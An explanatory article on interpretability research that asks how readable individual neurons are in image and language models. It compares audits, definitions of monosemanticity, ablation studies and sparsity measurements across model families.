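Nearly all the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were hard to interpret. Cammarata blames the model's architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the retrained model's last layer easy to interpret.

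He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found all of them broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron might respond to every kind of car, while in a larger version, several neurons would each respond to a particular kind. This doesn't quite match Olah's conjecture that models of middling ability form confused concepts. The small versions had coarse concepts, but not confused ones, and the original model's confusion seems to have come from its design.

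The result also appears to conflict with *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which networks with too few dimensions made unrelated features share them. But Elhage and colleagues built most of those networks' inputs from unrelated features, so no broader concept could replace two of them. A network that has too few neurons to represent sports cars and taxis separately can use one for cars and lose only some detail. Superposition could therefore be the best solution in the toy task and a poor one for many natural images, though nobody has tested this explanation by varying how closely the features are related.

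Findings from AlexNet, another old image model, suggest the opposite. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the 2012 model's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and found that the neurons gave less complete explanations that were harder to interpret. If Cammarata is right about architecture, AlexNet may be messy for the same kind of reason as the original InceptionV1. But the comparison also shows that a neuron with a clear description can be a poor guide to what a whole layer represents.

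### How a neuron branches out

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining cases arise through a process he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron gains a second function related to its first, then a third related to its second. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the model had combined unrelated functions at random.

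Under superposition, two meanings share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so one gives no clue to the other. If the neuron formed by recursive generalisation, each meaning grew out of an earlier one, and a researcher can look for the link. Cammarata saw this kind of growth even when he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture. The last layers were still messy, but the least readable neurons he followed had spread into neighbouring concepts. In a large language model, another apparent mixture of meanings responded to the letters "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali words. Decoding the addresses and translating the words revealed "pr" in both, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026).

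This would make circuits easier to understand without making them separate. A circuit for spelling and a circuit for home repairs could both run through the "diy" neuron. A researcher could reconstruct how they came to share it, but ablating it might still damage both.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In most recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is called a pole. The essay's most widely repeated number is Cammarata's estimate, from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

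He contrasts this with a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Mowshowitz points out that the two percentages measure different things. In the OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that these explanations captured more than half of the variance in the activations for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. An explanation had to predict how active the neuron would be on each token, so a neuron with one clear function could fail because the explanation was badly worded or the neuron's weak activations were irregular.

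The newer audit counts the jobs each pole has, which leaves more to judgement. It also separates meanings that the older count would have combined. For example, a neuron with large positive activations on legal documents and large negative ones on recipes would count as two clean poles, even though the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

A second audit helps separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. The network hadn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent comes from better tools and a different standard. The further rise to 90 percent could mean that newer and larger models have cleaner neurons, but it could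 also reflect differences in the models' design and training data, or the slightly different units used in the two audits.

Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figure, which depends on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and especially on how weak an activation the auditor includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, he found that about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. He included a single percentage in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

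### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who led the research on the Clock and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

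The objection has some merit. If any chain of associations can count as one meaning, "diy" and "do it yourself" easily qualify, but so might many pairs that a circuit researcher would want to keep apart. A narrower definition would risk splitting meanings that belong together. For example, an auditor who goes by words rather than sense would count two meanings, not one, for a neuron that responds to the same idiom in French and English.

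*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* traces much of this disagreement to the term itself. Researchers have called a unit monosemantic, meaning that it has a single meaning, for at least five different reasons:

- it responds to a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects one concept
- it has a short description in ordinary language
- it plays one causal role in the model's computation
- it can't be split into smaller components

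A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. A neuron's causal role matters most for circuits, because two unrelated inputs can require the same contribution from it. Two studies from November 2026 came closer to judging neurons by this role, by examining what neurons do in the model as well as what activates them.

### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the essay's companion paper, and Cammarata is a co-author. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model consists of many small blocks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and a shared expert processes every token.

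For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. If the loss had been 2.0, for example, it would have risen to 2.058, and the right answer on a typical token would have kept about 94 percent of its original probability.

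But an average can hide large failures. The same average increase would result if 99 tokens out of 100 were unaffected and the loss on the other rose by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely there. So weak activations might still matter for rare kinds of text, including some that safety researchers care about.

In the second part of the study, Tigges and colleagues examined what the strong activations do. For many passages, they traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped passages with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. The others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

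Grouping a neuron's uses by connections is better for circuit research than grouping them by topic, because two uses then count as different only if they involve different parts of the model. It also means that a description of a neuron with several modes is incomplete unless it covers the parts of the model around that neuron. The Colorado neuron's activation doesn't indicate which of its two words occurred, so later parts of the model need information from other neurons to distinguish them.

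Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to tell whether the neuron will be active in a passage, compared with random text | 95% correct |
| Ablate the neuron, then replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description | 73% of the recoverable damage repaired |
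| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first test is fairly easy to pass, because a vague description such as "text about the weather" would often rule out random passages. The second is more demanding, because the description has to predict the activation token by token and the model has to work with the predicted values. It is also the closest to a test of faithfulness, but it covers only one neuron at a time, and only the range where that neuron is most active. If an analyst replaced every neuron in a circuit with its description, the errors could build up, as they did when Yan and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2's weight matrices.

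### What neurons add to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons output. An MLP neuron can add only one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. That vector may be easier to interpret than the texts that activate the neuron.

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It activates both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", though the neuron looks clearly polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automatic description of the texts that activate it didn't mention the name.

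Shone and Dunlap tested three long-standing objections to studying neurons:

- **Neurons have several unrelated meanings.** In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.
- **Representations change from layer to layer.** When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

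The second finding helps with tracing circuits, since an edge from layer 5 to layer 20 is easier to label if the signal means the same thing at both ends. The third is more ambiguous. It makes the parts of the circuit readable, but it also confirms that there are many of them and that the model can do without any single one. The first finding is narrower than it might seem. A neuron that adds "John" has one output, but it still belongs to circuits about both software and the Bible, so the two circuits overlap.

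Readable neurons can be useful even without a circuit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed the models' behaviour about as effectively as trained methods.

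### More neurons in larger models

All the sparsity figures in the companion paper come from one model. On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, with no separate experts, and six were mixtures of experts. The group measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 percent.

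In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share in Google's Gemma 3 family fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose steeply:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
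| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

By this measure, larger models are cleaner if one looks at the share of neurons, but not if one looks at the number. The number matters more to a person trying to read a circuit, since 286,000 neurons are no easier to follow than 14,000 just because they make up a smaller part of the model.

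However, these numbers cover everything a model does to predict the next token of ordinary text, including grammar, style and the suppression of other words, so they aren't circuit sizes. The circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. The group also chose neurons by how active they were, and choosing them by their effects might require fewer. A fixed percentage rise in loss is also a stricter limit for a better model, which could account for some of the increase. A rise of 2.9 percent is 0.087 if the loss is 3.0, but only 0.058 if it is 2.0.

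The rising numbers also fit the essay's account of larger models. If one neuron for cars becomes several neurons for particular kinds of car, each is easier to describe, but a circuit that deals with cars in general now has to include them all. The same split could therefore make nodes cleaner and circuits larger.

inneratom-ai raises two further problems with the evidence from mixture-of-experts models. One is that the companion paper never ablated neurons in the shared expert. Counting those as well, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent to stay within the same limit. This is still a small share, and less than the largest Gemma 3 model needed.

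A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sent mostly computer code to one expert, every neuron in that expert would seem to specialise in code. In two models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the result may be different because the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The group invited Goodfire to respond and said that its next study would test the 90 percent estimate itself.

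### From readable neurons to a readable circuit

Readable neurons are relevant mainly to one of the five properties of a clean circuit, that its parts have describable roles. Even that property involves more than a list of descriptions of single neurons. In the modular-addition network that Yip and colleagues explained, the multiplication appears only in the sum over many neurons, so even perfect descriptions of each neuron would not have revealed it.

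Readable neurons are not sufficient for a readable circuit, and they are not strictly necessary either. The toy network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim has a short overall description even though all its neurons are polysemantic.

The connections between neurons are a separate source of difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression mainly occurs in the residual stream. On this view, a well-trained model that uses most of its capacity stores extra features there, where space is scarce, but not in its neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. As evidence, the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues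 found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. We would expect more pieces if the neurons were computing many more functions than there are neurons. But this result comes from a single small model, and the method could have missed some pieces.

If Linsefors is right, circuits in language models should have fairly clean nodes and messy edges. Arora and colleagues found roughly this in Llama, where circuits needed few neurons but a great many edges. Linsefors's view would also mean that successful neuron descriptions can't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model.

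A catalogue of MLP neurons also leaves out attention heads. It would omit the entire induction circuit and the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for identifying indirect objects.

Nanda's concern about completeness applies even to a model whose neurons are all readable. In an example Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but combinations do carry information that single neurons lack. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations presumably mean nothing, and researchers can't tell from a catalogue of single neurons which ones are meaningful.
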